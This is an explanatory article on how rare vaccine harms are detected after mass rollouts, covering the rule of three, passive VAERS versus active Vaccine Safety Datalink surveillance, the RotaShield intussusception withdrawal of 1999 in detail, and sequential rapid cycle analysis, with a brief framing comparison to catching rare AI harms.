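# How fast rare vaccine harms are detected after mass rollouts, from RotaShield to COVID-19 myocarditis, and whether AI harms could be caught as quickly

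## Why are some vaccine harms found only after millions of doses?

Vaccine safety surveillance is the monitoring of people's health after a vaccine enters general use. Regulators license vaccines based on clinical trials, which usually enrol tens of thousands of people at most, and a national programme may then reach millions within months. Some harms are so rare that they are detected only in the much larger group. In 1999, US officials linked RotaShield, the first licensed rotavirus vaccine, to intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one segment folds into the next, and the vaccine left the market. In 2021, health authorities found that the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 occasionally caused myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle. AI developers also test products on a limited number of cases before releasing them to a very large public, so the speed of vaccine monitoring is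 a useful benchmark for how soon rare AI harms might be caught.

An adverse event is any medical problem that follows vaccination, whether or not the vaccine caused it. Among millions of vaccinated people, many will fall ill within a week for unrelated reasons. Investigators therefore first look for a signal, a result that crosses a threshold for investigation, and then ask whether the vaccine is the cause. How soon a signal can appear depends heavily on exposure, which is the number of doses given or people vaccinated by a certain date.

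### The rule of three

If none of n vaccine recipients suffers a particular harm, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If each recipient's risk is p, the chance that all n escape harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives a value very close to 3/n when p is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave the rule for groups of more than 30 and urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a series of operations with no complications.

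If 10,000 people receive a vaccine in a trial and none develops a particular illness, the upper limit of the estimated risk is 3 in 10,000, or about 1 in 3,300. The trial therefore cannot rule out a risk that would cause 1,200 cases among four million vaccinated children.

If the true risk of a harm is 1 in 10,000, a trial with 10,000 recipients has a 63% chance of including at least one case. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 recipients, or about 300,000 if the risk is 1 in 100,000.

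One case proves very little, though. In a trial with equal vaccine and placebo groups, three cases of a condition would all fall in the vaccine group by luck one time in eight, even if the vaccine were harmless. The split must be at least six to none to be statistically significant on a conventional two-sided test, and at a risk of 1 in 10,000, a trial needs 60,000 vaccine recipients to expect six cases. RotaShield's trials had found a small, inconclusive imbalance of this kind. The National Academies' *Data Monitoring and Evaluation* (2025), a chapter of a review of US vaccine monitoring, says trials usually have at most about 50,000 participants and concludes that they lack the statistical power to find events rarer than roughly 1 in 10,000 doses.

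Trial size is only part of the problem. Trials usually enrol people who are otherwise healthy, as Li, Weintraub and colleagues point out in *Meningococcal conjugate vaccine safety surveillance in the Vaccine Safety Datalink* (2018), so a harm confined to a particular group may have few chances to appear. If a harm affects 1 in 10,000 people, a trial with 30,000 vaccine recipients has a 95% chance of including at least one case. If it occurs at that rate in only a tenth of the population, the trial includes about 3,000 people at risk and the chance drops to 26%. Detection also depends on how long and how carefully investigators follow participants. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper, advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

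### Waiting for reports and searching records

After a vaccine is licensed, health agencies have two ways of looking for harms the trials missed. In passive surveillance, they wait for doctors, patients or manufacturers to send in reports. In active surveillance, they look for cases themselves, and the most developed systems search the health records of a defined population. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS, 2017) distinguishes the two by whether the doctor or family must take the first step, as in a passive system, or the agency must. CIOMS calls passive reporting the cornerstone of vaccine safety work because it is inexpensive, can cover an entire country and can pick up problems that nobody thought to look for.

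The main passive system in the United States is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have run together since 1990. Clinicians and manufacturers must by law report certain events, and patients and carers may report any event. VAERS staff accept every report without judging whether the vaccine caused the event. For serious events after COVID-19 vaccines, and for a list of conditions of special interest, they also requested medical records.

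A count of VAERS reports does not show how often a vaccine causes harm. Many events go unreported, while news coverage and the novelty of a vaccine prompt people to report more. VAERS also has no comparison group of unvaccinated people, so the reports alone cannot show how much illness would have occurred anyway. And for most of its history, nobody knew exactly how many people had received each vaccine. The National Academies' *Vaccine Safety Research, Data Access, and Public Trust* (2005) described this as a lack of "denominator data" and concluded that nobody could calculate rates from VAERS with any precision.

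Analysts partly got around the missing denominator by dividing the share of a new vaccine's reports that mentioned a given condition by the corresponding share for other vaccines. If 2% of reports after the new vaccine mention seizures and 0.5% do so after the others, this "proportional reporting ratio" is 4. The usual threshold for a signal is a ratio of at least 2, with at least three reports and a statistical test showing that chance is an unlikely explanation. The method worked poorly for COVID-19 vaccines because reporting was so much heavier than for earlier vaccines that the comparison lost much of its meaning.

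The federal government required a record of every COVID-19 vaccine dose, including the manufacturer and the recipient's age and sex, so analysts could finally divide the number of reports by the number of doses. According to the National Academies, they still expected this rate to fall below the true frequency of the illness because reporting was incomplete. A reported rate that only approached the illness's normal frequency was therefore enough to justify a clinical review.

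How much people report also depends on whether it is worth their time. In October 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed paying physicians to file VAERS reports. In *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, an opinion piece for the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease centre CIDRAP, the physician Jake Scott objected that payment would raise the number of recorded injuries whether or not real injuries rose. That seems right about the raw counts. More complete reporting could still help reviewers spot an unusual illness, but it would make comparisons with earlier years harder.

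The Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD), which also dates from 1990, is the CDC's main active system. CDC's *About the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD)* lists 13 health care organizations as member sites, 11 that supply electronic records and two that supply expertise. The records cover more than 12 million people and show which vaccines each person received, when, which were given together, and what illnesses clinicians diagnosed at any visit. Because the health plans know who their members are, analysts can count the vaccinated, the unvaccinated and the sick in one population and calculate actual rates of illness. Every week they compare how often chosen illnesses occur in vaccinated people and in a comparison group, using statistical thresholds that allow for repeated looks at the data.

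The Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD) covers only twelve million people, about 3.5% of the US population, and they all belong to a handful of health systems. If a harm produces 100 cases across the country, the VSD may include only three or four of them.

The weekly comparisons can also miss harms because analysts choose a short list of conditions in advance, with a fixed number of days after vaccination for each. Li and colleagues warn that a harm off the list or outside those days will be missed. Their own study instead screened 4,046 diagnoses and groups of diagnoses over 546 possible time windows after 1.25 million first doses of a meningitis vaccine. It found skin reactions, fever and hives, which doctors already knew about, and pleurisy, an inflammation around the lungs, which on inspection was probably a false alarm. Such a wide search is feasible, but someone has to check what it finds.

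### How many cases to expect

Both kinds of surveillance come down to comparing the cases that have occurred with the cases that would have occurred anyway. The second number comes from the background rate, which is how often an event occurs in similar people without the vaccine. Analysts count only the risk interval, the days after vaccination in which a harm caused by the vaccine ought to appear. The calculation is:

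expected cases = doses × background rate per person per year × (days in the risk interval ÷ 365)

Suppose a condition strikes 10 in every 100,000 people a year, and a vaccine that might cause it would do so within seven days. If clinics have given 3.65 million doses, the seven days after each dose add up to 70,000 person-years. At the usual rate, 7 people would be expected to develop the condition in the week after vaccination even if the vaccine never causes it.

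If the vaccine does cause the condition in one recipient out of 50,000, it adds 73 cases, and anyone with complete records would find 80 where they expected 7. But if only one case in ten were reported to VAERS, its staff would have 8 reports, which would look ordinary next to the 7 expected cases.

To allow for this, *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, a guide for drug-safety staff, recommends calculating how likely the observed number of cases would be by chance, then repeating the calculation with that number multiplied by up to ten. In the example, multiplying by ten restores the missing 72 cases. But if the vaccine had been harmless and half of the 7 background cases had been reported, multiplying by ten would have produced about 35 cases instead of 7. The true reporting fraction is usually unknown, so the method gives a wide range of answers.

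The background rate also has to come from people of the same age and sex as those vaccinated, because an average for the whole population can be several times too high or too low for a group such as teenagers.

### Five delays between the first dose and a decision

Several things have to happen before a regulator can act on a rare harm, and each takes time.

1. Exposure builds up. Until enough people have received the vaccine, there are too few cases for anyone to notice. In the invented example, 250,000 doses would produce about five extra cases against half a case expected, which chance alone would match roughly once in 7,000 tries. A system covering 3.5% of the population would not hold that many doses until the country had given about seven million.
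2. The illness appears and a clinician diagnoses it. A severe allergic reaction takes minutes. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, can begin weeks after a dose, and a patient with vague symptoms may put off seeing a doctor.
3. The case reaches the people who are watching. In a passive system somebody must suspect the vaccine and file a report. In an active system nobody needs to suspect anything, but the diagnosis still has to find its way into the database.
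4. Analysts compare the count with what they expected, read medical records to confirm the cases, and look for other explanations. During the COVID-19 campaign CDC staff reviewed serious VAERS reports daily and met weekly to discuss signals.
5. Officials decide what to do. They may issue a warning, pause the programme, restrict the vaccine to certain ages or withdraw it, and they have to weigh the harm against the disease that the vaccine prevents.

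Vaccination continues during the last four of these. At a million doses a day, a three-week gap between the case that reveals the harm and the regulator's decision adds 21 million doses. The number of doses given by the day a regulator acts is therefore a poor guide to how many were needed to detect the harm. A fast programme will reach the number of cases needed for detection sooner than a slow one, but will still have vaccinated far more people by the time anyone responds.

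### Which harms come to light soonest

A low background rate helps detection most. If the vaccine that adds 73 cases in 3.65 million doses caused a common condition instead, one that strikes 1,000 in every 100,000 people a year, the expected number of cases would be 700 and the observed number 773. An error of one-tenth in the background rate would produce a gap of about that size even if the vaccine caused no cases. With the rare condition, the same error shifts the expected count only from 7 to less than 8.

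When a harm appears soon after vaccination, it can be diagnosed sooner, and analysts count fewer coincidental cases alongside it. If they had to watch for six weeks instead of one, they would expect 42 coincidental cases of the rare condition instead of 7, in addition to the same 73 caused by the vaccine. A short gap between vaccination and illness also makes a doctor or parent more likely to connect the two and report the case.

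Harms with distinctive symptoms are reported and analyzed faster. VAERS reports generally cannot establish cause, but the National Academies accept that they may come close for two kinds of event. One is anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, within minutes of the injection. The other is an illness that doctors had not previously recognized, such as the combination of blood clots and low platelets that followed some COVID-19 vaccines. In both, coincidence is so unlikely that a few well-documented cases are strong evidence.

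A vaccine that slightly raised the rate of heart attacks among people over 70, some months after the dose, would be far harder to detect. Few doctors would report a heart attack at that age as a possible vaccine harm. Active surveillance would find the excess only if analysts had chosen to monitor heart attacks, tracked them for months after the dose, and knew the background rate very accurately.

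## How was the RotaShield bowel obstruction risk found in 1999?

Intussusception after RotaShield was one of the easier vaccine harms to detect. The condition is rare, doctors can confirm it with imaging, and most of the cases the vaccine caused began within a week or two of a dose. The trials had also given officials a reason to look for it. Even so, CDC did not advise doctors to stop using RotaShield until ten and a half months after it was licensed, and by then it had received no more reports of intussusception than would be expected by chance.

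### A hint in the trials

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In the 1990s it put about 50,000 American children in hospital each year and killed 20 to 40 of them. Worldwide it killed roughly 600,000 children a year. RotaShield, made by Wyeth, was a live vaccine that infants swallowed at two, four and six months of age. In trials it prevented at least half of rotavirus diarrhoea cases and almost all hospital stays for the disease.

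Five of the 10,054 infants vaccinated in the trials developed intussusception, as did one of 4,633 controls. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, a later account for the public, says these figures come from 27 trials of several candidate rotavirus vaccines. Only about 7,000 infants had received RotaShield itself.

The rate was 2.3 times as high in the vaccinated group, but the difference was not statistically significant. By chance alone, at least five of six cases would have occurred in the larger, vaccinated group about 39% of the time. Even without the vaccine, about five in every 10,000 American infants developed the condition in their first year.

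The timing was ambiguous too. Three of the five vaccinated infants fell ill within a week of a dose, which looked suspicious. But all five had received a second or third dose, whereas later cases mostly followed the first, so most of the trial cases may have been coincidental. Experts later settled on a risk of about 1 in 10,000, at which the vaccine would have caused only about one case in trials of this size.

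Wyeth still listed intussusception as a possible adverse reaction on the package insert because of the imbalance. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises CDC on vaccine use, recommended monitoring for it after licensure. FDA required Wyeth to fund a safety study at Northern California Kaiser Permanente, a large health plan. VAERS also gained a search term for the condition, according to the review *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*.

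### From the first report to the withdrawal

FDA licensed RotaShield on 31 August 1998. VAERS received the first report of intussusception after RotaShield on 18 December, and had ten by 2 June 1999. CDC's 2004 retrospective, *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, notes that VAERS had received only four such reports for other vaccines in the previous eight years.

CDC staff began a formal investigation on 27 May, after the ninth report, and alerted ACIP on 17 June. By 7 July VAERS held 15 reports from seven states. Doctors had confirmed all 15 cases with imaging. Eight infants needed surgery, and one lost 18 centimetres of bowel, but all recovered.

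On 15 July, CDC (1999) recommended that doctors and parents postpone the vaccine until at least November. Wyeth suspended distribution the next day and withdrew every lot on 15 October. By then, FDA (1999) explained, further VAERS reports and early results from CDC's studies also pointed to a link. ACIP withdrew its recommendation of the vaccine on 22 October.

Seven weeks passed between the start of the investigation and the advice to stop vaccinating. Clinics had given about 5,500 doses a day on average since licensure, so they probably gave at least 250,000 more doses during those weeks.

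### The July 1999 calculation

CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, the report that accompanied the July recommendation, compared the VAERS cases with the number that chance would produce. Wyeth had distributed about 1.8 million doses by 1 June and estimated that clinics had given 1.5 million of them. Hospital records from New York for 1991 to 1997 supplied the background rate, 51 cases per 100,000 infant-years. (An infant-year is one infant observed for one year.) The number of cases expected in the week after a dose was therefore:

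1,500,000 × (51 ÷ 100,000) × (7 ÷ 365) ≈ 15

CDC estimated that 14 to 16 cases of bowel obstruction would occur by chance alone. VAERS had reports of 11 infants who had received a dose before 1 June and fallen ill within a week, which at face value was fewer than expected.

Both inputs were uncertain. The number of doses was the manufacturer's estimate, and *Intussusception, Rotavirus, and Oral Vaccines* (Peter and Myers, 2002), a summary of an expert workshop, put it at only about one million. That would cut the expected number of cases to ten. CDC has since said that nobody knows exactly how many infants received the vaccine.

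The New York background rate was probably too high for the vaccinated infants because it was an average for the whole first year of life. Many of these infants were only two or three months old, and intussusception is most common somewhat later. In Minnesota, the median age of infants with the condition was seven months among the unvaccinated and four months among the vaccinated. A later CDC analysis, using two sets of incidence figures, put the expected number of cases at 7 to 16.

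### Why CDC acted anyway

CDC's first reason was that, because of under-reporting, the real number of cases might be much higher. If clinicians had reported half of them, 11 reports would mean 22 affected infants, well above 15.

The cases also clustered, with 13 of the 15 infants falling ill after their first dose and 12 of the 15 within a week of a dose. Some clustering would have appeared even if the vaccine were harmless, because a new programme gives more first doses than later ones and doctors more readily report early illnesses. But 11 of the 12 early cases began on the third, fourth or fifth day, and none began on the first or second, when a doctor would have had most reason to suspect the vaccine. Selective reporting does not easily explain this delay. A delay of a few days is plausible for a live virus that multiplies in the gut, although researchers never established how the vaccine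 caused the obstruction.

CDC then turned to two sources that did not depend on voluntary reports. In the first, the Kaiser study, investigators searched hospital diagnoses and records of barium enemas, which are used to diagnose and treat intussusception. Between 1 December 1998 and 10 June 1999, Kaiser gave 16,627 doses to 9,802 infants. Nine infants in the plan developed intussusception. Three of them had been vaccinated, and they fell ill 3, 15 and 58 days after a dose.

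| Kaiser infants | Cases per 100,000 infant-years | Age-adjusted relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Never vaccinated | 45 | comparison group |
| Vaccinated at any time | 125 | 1.9 (0.5 to 7.7) |
| Vaccinated in the past three weeks | 219 | 3.7 (0.7 to 19) |
| Vaccinated in the past week | 314 | 5.7 (0.7 to 50) |

The risk rose as the window narrowed, as expected if the vaccine were causing illness soon after a dose. But every confidence interval included 1, the value for no increase, and the rate of 314 was based on one infant.

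Minnesota's health department found 18 cases among infants, five of them vaccinated. All five had fallen ill within two weeks of a dose, three of them within one week. Distributors had sent 62,916 doses to the state, and investigators assumed that clinics had given 85% of them. On that assumption, the rate in the week after a dose was 292 cases per 100,000 infant-years, close to Kaiser's 314. At the New York background rate, about half a case would have occurred in that week instead of three. Four of the five vaccinated infants needed surgery, compared with five of the 13 unvaccinated infants.

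CDC acknowledged that neither study was large enough to establish a statistically significant difference, but said that the agreement between Kaiser, Minnesota and VAERS "raises strong concerns". This was a reasonable judgement, because the three sources had different weaknesses. For example, neither under-reporting nor an error in Wyeth's national dose estimate could have inflated the Kaiser rate.

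Pausing vaccination was an easier decision than it would have been in December, because rotavirus is a winter disease in the United States and the next season was four to six months away in most areas. CDC expected better data within that time, so a pause until November would leave few infants exposed to the virus without protection.

### What the later reports revealed

News of the suspension brought in many more reports. By the end of 1999, VAERS had received 112 reports of intussusception that began before 15 August, and reviewers confirmed 98 of them. *Intussusception among recipients of rotavirus vaccine* (Zanardi, 2001) found that 60 of the 98 infants fell ill within a week of a dose, when chance would have produced between 7 and 16. In July, CDC had known of only 12 infants who fell ill within a week of a dose.

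The later reports also showed that the harm was more serious than it had first appeared. *Intussusception, Infection, and Immunization* (Kombo, Gerber and colleagues, 2001), a summary of an earlier workshop, reported that of the 60 infants who fell ill within a week of vaccination, 32 had surgery, seven lost part of their bowel and one died. Forty-nine of the cases followed the first dose, ten the second and one the third.

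Few of these additional infants can have received the vaccine after CDC's warning, because doctors had largely stopped giving it and CDC knew of no cases among infants vaccinated after 16 July. Most of the early cases must therefore have begun before the suspension or within days of it. Some would eventually have reached VAERS without publicity, because reports often arrive weeks late. Still, the 15 reports on file in early July were only about a seventh of the number reviewers later confirmed.

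Verstraeten, Baughman and colleagues (2001), in *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance*, estimated what share of cases had been reported to VAERS. They compared VAERS with cases that two CDC studies had found in medical records for the same 19 states and months. If VAERS contains about half of the cases found independently, it probably contains about half of all cases. They identified 84 cases in total, matched 35 across the sources and estimated that VAERS had captured 47% of all cases.

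That figure, often quoted by CDC and others, overstates the share of cases VAERS had when the decision was made. VAERS had only 15 reports from the whole country on 7 July, so at least 20 of the 35 matched reports must have arrived later. By proportion, VAERS held at most about 20% of the cases in early July. Multiplying the 11 early reports by five gives 55, nearly four times the 15 expected by chance. The harm was already large enough to stand out clearly, but most of the evidence was still in hospital files.

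### The studies that confirmed the link

The investigation CDC had started in May became a case-control study, which compares people who have an illness with similar people who do not. In *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine*, Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues (2001) searched hospital and radiology records in 19 states for infants who had intussusception between November 1998 and June 1999. They matched each infant with four healthy infants of the same age born at the same hospital, and checked vaccination records with the children's doctors.

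Of the 429 infants with intussusception, 17.2% had received RotaShield, against 12.8% of the 1,763 controls. The difference looks modest because these figures include infants vaccinated months earlier, whose period of raised risk had passed. From 3 to 14 days after a first dose, the odds of intussusception were 21.7 times as high as without the vaccine (95% confidence interval 9.6 to 48.9). From 3 to 7 days, they were 37 times as high. The increase after the second dose was smaller.

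Vaccinated infants might differ from unvaccinated ones in ways that matching does not remove. Murphy and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis of only the infants who had developed intussusception, comparing how often it began soon after a dose with how often it began at other times. The rate was 29.4 times as high 3 to 14 days after the first dose, so the link to the vaccine did not depend on the choice of controls.

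Kramarz and colleagues, also in 2001, reported a cohort study, which compares how often vaccinated and unvaccinated people fall ill over time. It used the records of 463,277 children in ten health plans, 56,253 of whom had received RotaShield. CDC reports that vaccinated infants were 30 times as likely to develop intussusception three to seven days after the first dose (95% confidence interval 8.8 to 104.9). Chart review confirmed only 60% of the 67 cases first identified by computer.

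Studies of two designs found large increases in risk in the same few days after the same dose, so an expert panel at a September 2001 workshop concluded that the vaccine caused intussusception. Disagreement remained over how many cases it caused.

### How large was the risk?

A relative risk of 30 is less alarming than it sounds, because it applied for only a few days to a condition that is very rare at any given time. The attributable risk, the number of extra cases per infant vaccinated, is more useful for policy, but estimates of it differed by a factor of more than 100.

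| Source of estimate | Infants vaccinated for each case caused |
|---|---|
| Early CDC estimate | 2,500 to 5,000 |
| Murphy and colleagues, 19 states | 4,670 to 9,474 |
| Kramarz and colleagues, ten health plans | 11,073 |
| Simonsen's first study of hospital admissions, ten states | 66,000 to 302,000 |
| Simonsen's second study of hospital admissions, 20 states | 13,500 to 31,500 |
| Expert panel, 2001 | about 10,000 (5,000 to 12,000) |

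Lone Simonsen, an epidemiologist at the US National Institutes of Health, and colleagues produced the lowest risk estimates by comparing total hospital admissions for intussusception before and during the vaccine's use. In ten states, infant admissions had risen by only 1%, or by 4% after adjustment for an earlier downward trend. A study of New York hospitals also found no appreciable increase.

Simonsen's group suggested that RotaShield mostly triggered intussusception in infants who would have developed it anyway. If so, the vaccine brought cases forward by weeks or months, and fewer later cases would offset the early surge. In Genome Biology's *Good news on rotavirus vaccine?* (2004), Simonsen compared the effect to "shaking the apple tree". Paul Offit, an infectious-disease specialist in Philadelphia, told the journal that such a vaccine might even help, since the obstruction would happen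 when parents and doctors were watching for it.

However, counts of total admissions were a weak test of this idea because only about 13% of infants had received the vaccine. In a national birth cohort of 3.8 million, that is about 490,000 infants, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 would add 49 cases to the roughly 1,900 that occur every year. An increase of 2.5% is hard to distinguish from ordinary yearly variation, so the hospital data were compatible with both the trigger theory and the panel's estimate.

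A better test was to follow vaccinated infants for longer and look for a later drop in cases that would offset the early excess. CDC's researchers did this in the health plans and found no such drop. After three weeks, the risk was about the same in vaccinated and unvaccinated infants. The numbers were small, and Peter and Myers record that the panel called the theory intriguing but unproven. CDC later treated the follow-up as evidence against the theory.

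The argument about age has held up better. When RotaShield arrived, many doctors gave it to older infants who had missed the usual start at two months. Simonsen, Viboud and colleagues (2005), in *More on RotaShield and Intussusception*, reanalysed CDC's case-control data and found that infants aged 90 days or more had received 38% of first doses but had 80% of the intussusception cases linked to a first dose. A first dose was therefore about six and a half times as risky for them as for younger infants. The researchers projected one case per 11,000 to 16,000 infants if doses were given at two, four and six months as recommended, and one per 38,000 to 59,000 if infants received two doses starting in the newborn period.

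CDC's early analysis had found no significant difference by age. In the week of highest risk, the odds ratio was 28 for infants vaccinated at one to two months, 21 at three to five months and 31 at six to eight months. The two findings can be reconciled because an odds ratio measures how many times the vaccine multiplies the usual risk, and the usual risk is lower in very young infants. A ratio of 28 in the youngest group can therefore mean fewer added cases than a ratio of 21 in older infants. CDC's estimates were also very imprecise, with a confidence interval for the youngest group running from 3 to 265, so the analysis could have missed a real difference.

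If Simonsen and colleagues are right, the catch-up doses caused a large share of the harm and also made it easier to detect. Vaccinating only two-month-olds would have injured fewer infants per dose, but the programme might have given many more doses before anyone noticed the harm.

### Did the withdrawal cost lives?

Even within the United States, it was not obvious whether the vaccine did more harm than good. If 90% of the 3.8 million infants born each year had received RotaShield, a risk of 1 in 10,000 would have meant about 340 extra cases of intussusception a year. About one of those infants would have died at the 0.3% fatality rate for developed countries, or about six at the rate in the early VAERS reports, which included one death among 60 cases. Rotavirus was killing 20 to 40 American children a year and hospitalizing 50,000, so the vaccine would probably have prevented more deaths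 than it caused, and far more hospital stays.

Besides the totals, officials considered that the vaccine injured healthy infants who would normally have been at low risk of intussusception, and that about half of those who fell ill soon after a dose needed surgery. Doctors also believed that oral rehydration, a drink of salts and sugar, could prevent most of the severe complications of rotavirus in the United States. At the 2001 workshop, David Salisbury of the UK Department of Health asked what risk of intussusception the country would have accepted to keep the vaccine, but no agreed answer emerged.

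The case for the vaccine was much stronger in poorer countries. Charles Weijer, a Canadian bioethicist, called it "imperialistic" to apply the American standard where 1 in 200 children died of rotavirus. He calculated that RotaShield would have caused 2,000 to 3,000 deaths at worst, according to VAXreport's *Vaccines enter battle against an intestinal virus*. *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* (Bhan and Green, 2011) puts rotavirus deaths in Africa and Asia at about 500,000 a year and argues that the vaccine might have prevented most of them.

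Even where surgery is hard to reach and intussusception is much deadlier, the vaccine would save far more children than it killed. The workshop heard of fatality rates as high as 54% in developing countries. Among 10,000 infants in a country with Weijer's death rate, rotavirus would kill 50. A vaccine that prevented only half of those deaths would save 25 children, while one extra case of intussusception, at 54% fatality, would lead to about half a death on average.

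A more serious difficulty was that nobody knew whether RotaShield would work well enough in those countries. The study *Global Illness and Deaths Caused by Rotavirus Disease in Children* lists the lack of efficacy data from developing countries among the reasons the vaccine's prospects there faded, along with political and ethical objections. A health minister would have found it hard to offer poor children a vaccine that the United States had just rejected as unsafe.

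CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* noted that ACIP's decision might not apply where rotavirus was a greater threat. In February 2000, participants at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that it would be unethical not to study rotavirus vaccines further. But RotaShield was licensed only in the United States, and no country was using it after Wyeth withdrew it.

The objection is therefore right about the balance of risks, but the number of lives lost is uncertain. RotaShield would have needed years of work to secure trials, licences, funding and a willing manufacturer before it could save many children in Africa or Asia. The withdrawal led to deaths to the extent that it delayed this work. It also slowed later vaccines, because Merck and GlaxoSmithKline had to make their trials about six times larger to look for intussusception. Both vaccines were still in final-stage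 trials in 2004.

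## How does rapid cycle analysis work, and would it have caught RotaShield sooner?

When CDC advised doctors to stop using RotaShield, most of the evidence against the vaccine was still in hospital files. Rapid cycle analysis searches such files every week while a new vaccine comes into use. The Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD) adopted the method in 2005. Researchers have twice tested a system of this kind on old RotaShield records, adding them a week at a time, to see when it would have detected the problem. Both times it did so at about the time that reports were reaching VAERS.

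### The meningitis vaccine study

The VSD first used the method on a vaccine against meningococcal disease, a bacterial infection that can cause meningitis. US doctors began giving it routinely to older children and adolescents in early 2005. By that summer VAERS had four reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which causes paralysis that is usually temporary, in vaccinated people. *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events* (Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2007) describes how eight health plans looked for this and other harms.

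Every week, each plan updated its records of vaccinations and diagnoses. A coordinating centre then combined the plans' counts of how many people of each age and sex had received the vaccine and how many of them had developed each illness. Only these counts had to leave the plans, which largely avoided disputes over confidential data. Davis (2013), one of the system's developers, recalls in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* that researchers used to much richer data needed time to accept files with only five to ten variables. Davis thought it important to resist adding more, because larger files would take longer to prepare and disrupt the weekly schedule.

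The analysts chose the illnesses in advance. Each had to be serious, clearly defined, plausible as an effect of vaccination and already reported to a passive system. They excluded vague complaints such as dizziness, which earlier trials of the method suggested would cause false alarms. Guillain-Barré syndrome and facial paralysis met all the conditions. The team added seizures and thrombocytopenia, a low platelet count, to test the system, although they had no reason to think the vaccine caused either. The risk interval for all four was 42 days.

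The analysts then used two methods to estimate how many cases to expect without the vaccine. One was to multiply the number of doses by a historical background rate. About 1.4 in every 100,000 people develop Guillain-Barré syndrome each year, so after nearly 120,000 doses in two years they expected 0.18 cases.

The other was to match each vaccinated person with someone who had come for a check-up and had not received the vaccine. Strict matching by age, sex, health plan and week would have left about half the vaccinated group without a partner, so the analysts accepted partners of either sex, up to two years apart in age and eight weeks apart in time, and from another plan if necessary. This matched 99% of the vaccinations, but looser matching allows the two groups to differ more. After 106 weeks, the plans had recorded 20 seizures in the comparison group and 12 in the vaccinated group. The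 difference may have been due to chance, or the vaccinated children may have been healthier to begin with.

Matched comparisons are slow for rare illnesses because analysts must wait for cases to accumulate in either group. For facial paralysis, the first five cases would all have had to occur in vaccinated people to trigger an alarm. When analysts compare against a historical rate instead, they already know the illness is rare, so two early cases can be enough to trigger an alarm.

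But historical rates are unreliable when doctors' habits or record-keeping change. Davis's team found this when they tested their system on the switch from an older whooping cough vaccine to a newer one that trials had shown to be gentler. At first the newer vaccine appeared to cause more seizures, probably because the health plans had become better at recording them. The expected benefit appeared only after the team adjusted for this trend.

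Historical rates are still the usual comparison, but they are not always the fastest way to detect a harm. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, a review by Pfizer staff (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025), found them in 14 of 18 studies published between 2018 and mid-2024. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Using Routinely Collected Healthcare Data* measured how quickly several designs detected effects of known size. Designs that compare each person's risk interval with other periods in the same person's life were fastest in most situations, while historical comparisons did best in some, including when effects were large.

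An alarm from any of these comparisons only starts an investigation. Lieu and colleagues planned to check whether the cases clustered on particular days after vaccination, whether they came from one health plan or several, and whether medical records confirmed them. If doubt remained, they would run a separate study. Checking the records is very important for intussusception, because the RotaShield cohort study had many unconfirmed cases.

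### Why the weekly test needs a higher threshold

An ordinary statistical test at the 5% level has a one-in-twenty chance of raising a false alarm if analysts run it once. If they run 20 unrelated tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The problem is less severe for weekly tests of the same vaccine, because each test includes all the earlier data, but it is still serious. Suppose a vaccine is harmless and analysts run an ordinary test after every new case of some illness. By the time they would expect one case, the chance that they have already raised a false alarm is about 11%. By the time they would expect five, it is nearly 19%. Analysts usually watch several illnesses, which raises the chance of a false alarm further.

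The VSD's solution was to compute one measure of the excess every week and compare it with a threshold high enough for the whole series of tests. With historical rates, the measure is the log likelihood ratio. If c is the number of cases observed and u the number expected, then whenever c exceeds u:

log likelihood ratio = c ln(c/u) − (c − u)

When c is no greater than u, the ratio is zero. After 106 weeks of the meningitis vaccine study, two vaccinated people had developed thrombocytopenia, and the analysts expected 0.73 cases. (They had laboratory data for only about 83,000 of the doses.) The calculation is:

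2 × ln(2 ÷ 0.73) − (2 − 0.73) ≈ 2.02 − 1.27 ≈ 0.75

Lieu and colleagues, using unrounded figures, got 0.74. Two cases are therefore about twice as probable if the vaccine raises the risk to the level that best fits the data as they are if it has no effect. The threshold for an alarm, called the critical value, was 2.86, at which the observed count would be about 17 times as probable. The result was far below that threshold, even though the count was 2.7 times the expected number.

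The timing of the cases makes a large difference, because the expected number grows with every dose.

| Thrombocytopenia after vaccination | Observed | Expected | Log likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 12 | 1 | 0.083 | 1.58 |
| Week 52 | 1 | 0.253 | 0.63 |
| Week 106 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Week 12, if both cases had occurred by then | 2 | 0.083 | 4.45 |

The same two cases would have set off an alarm if both had occurred in the first 12 weeks.

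To set the threshold, analysts decide what risk of a false alarm they will accept over the whole period, usually 5%, and when they will stop if they find nothing. In this study, they planned to stop watching for thrombocytopenia once the expected number of cases reached one. A longer watch requires more tests, so it needs a higher threshold. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, calculate a threshold of 2.85 for a watch that ends at one expected case and 3.30 for one that ends at five.

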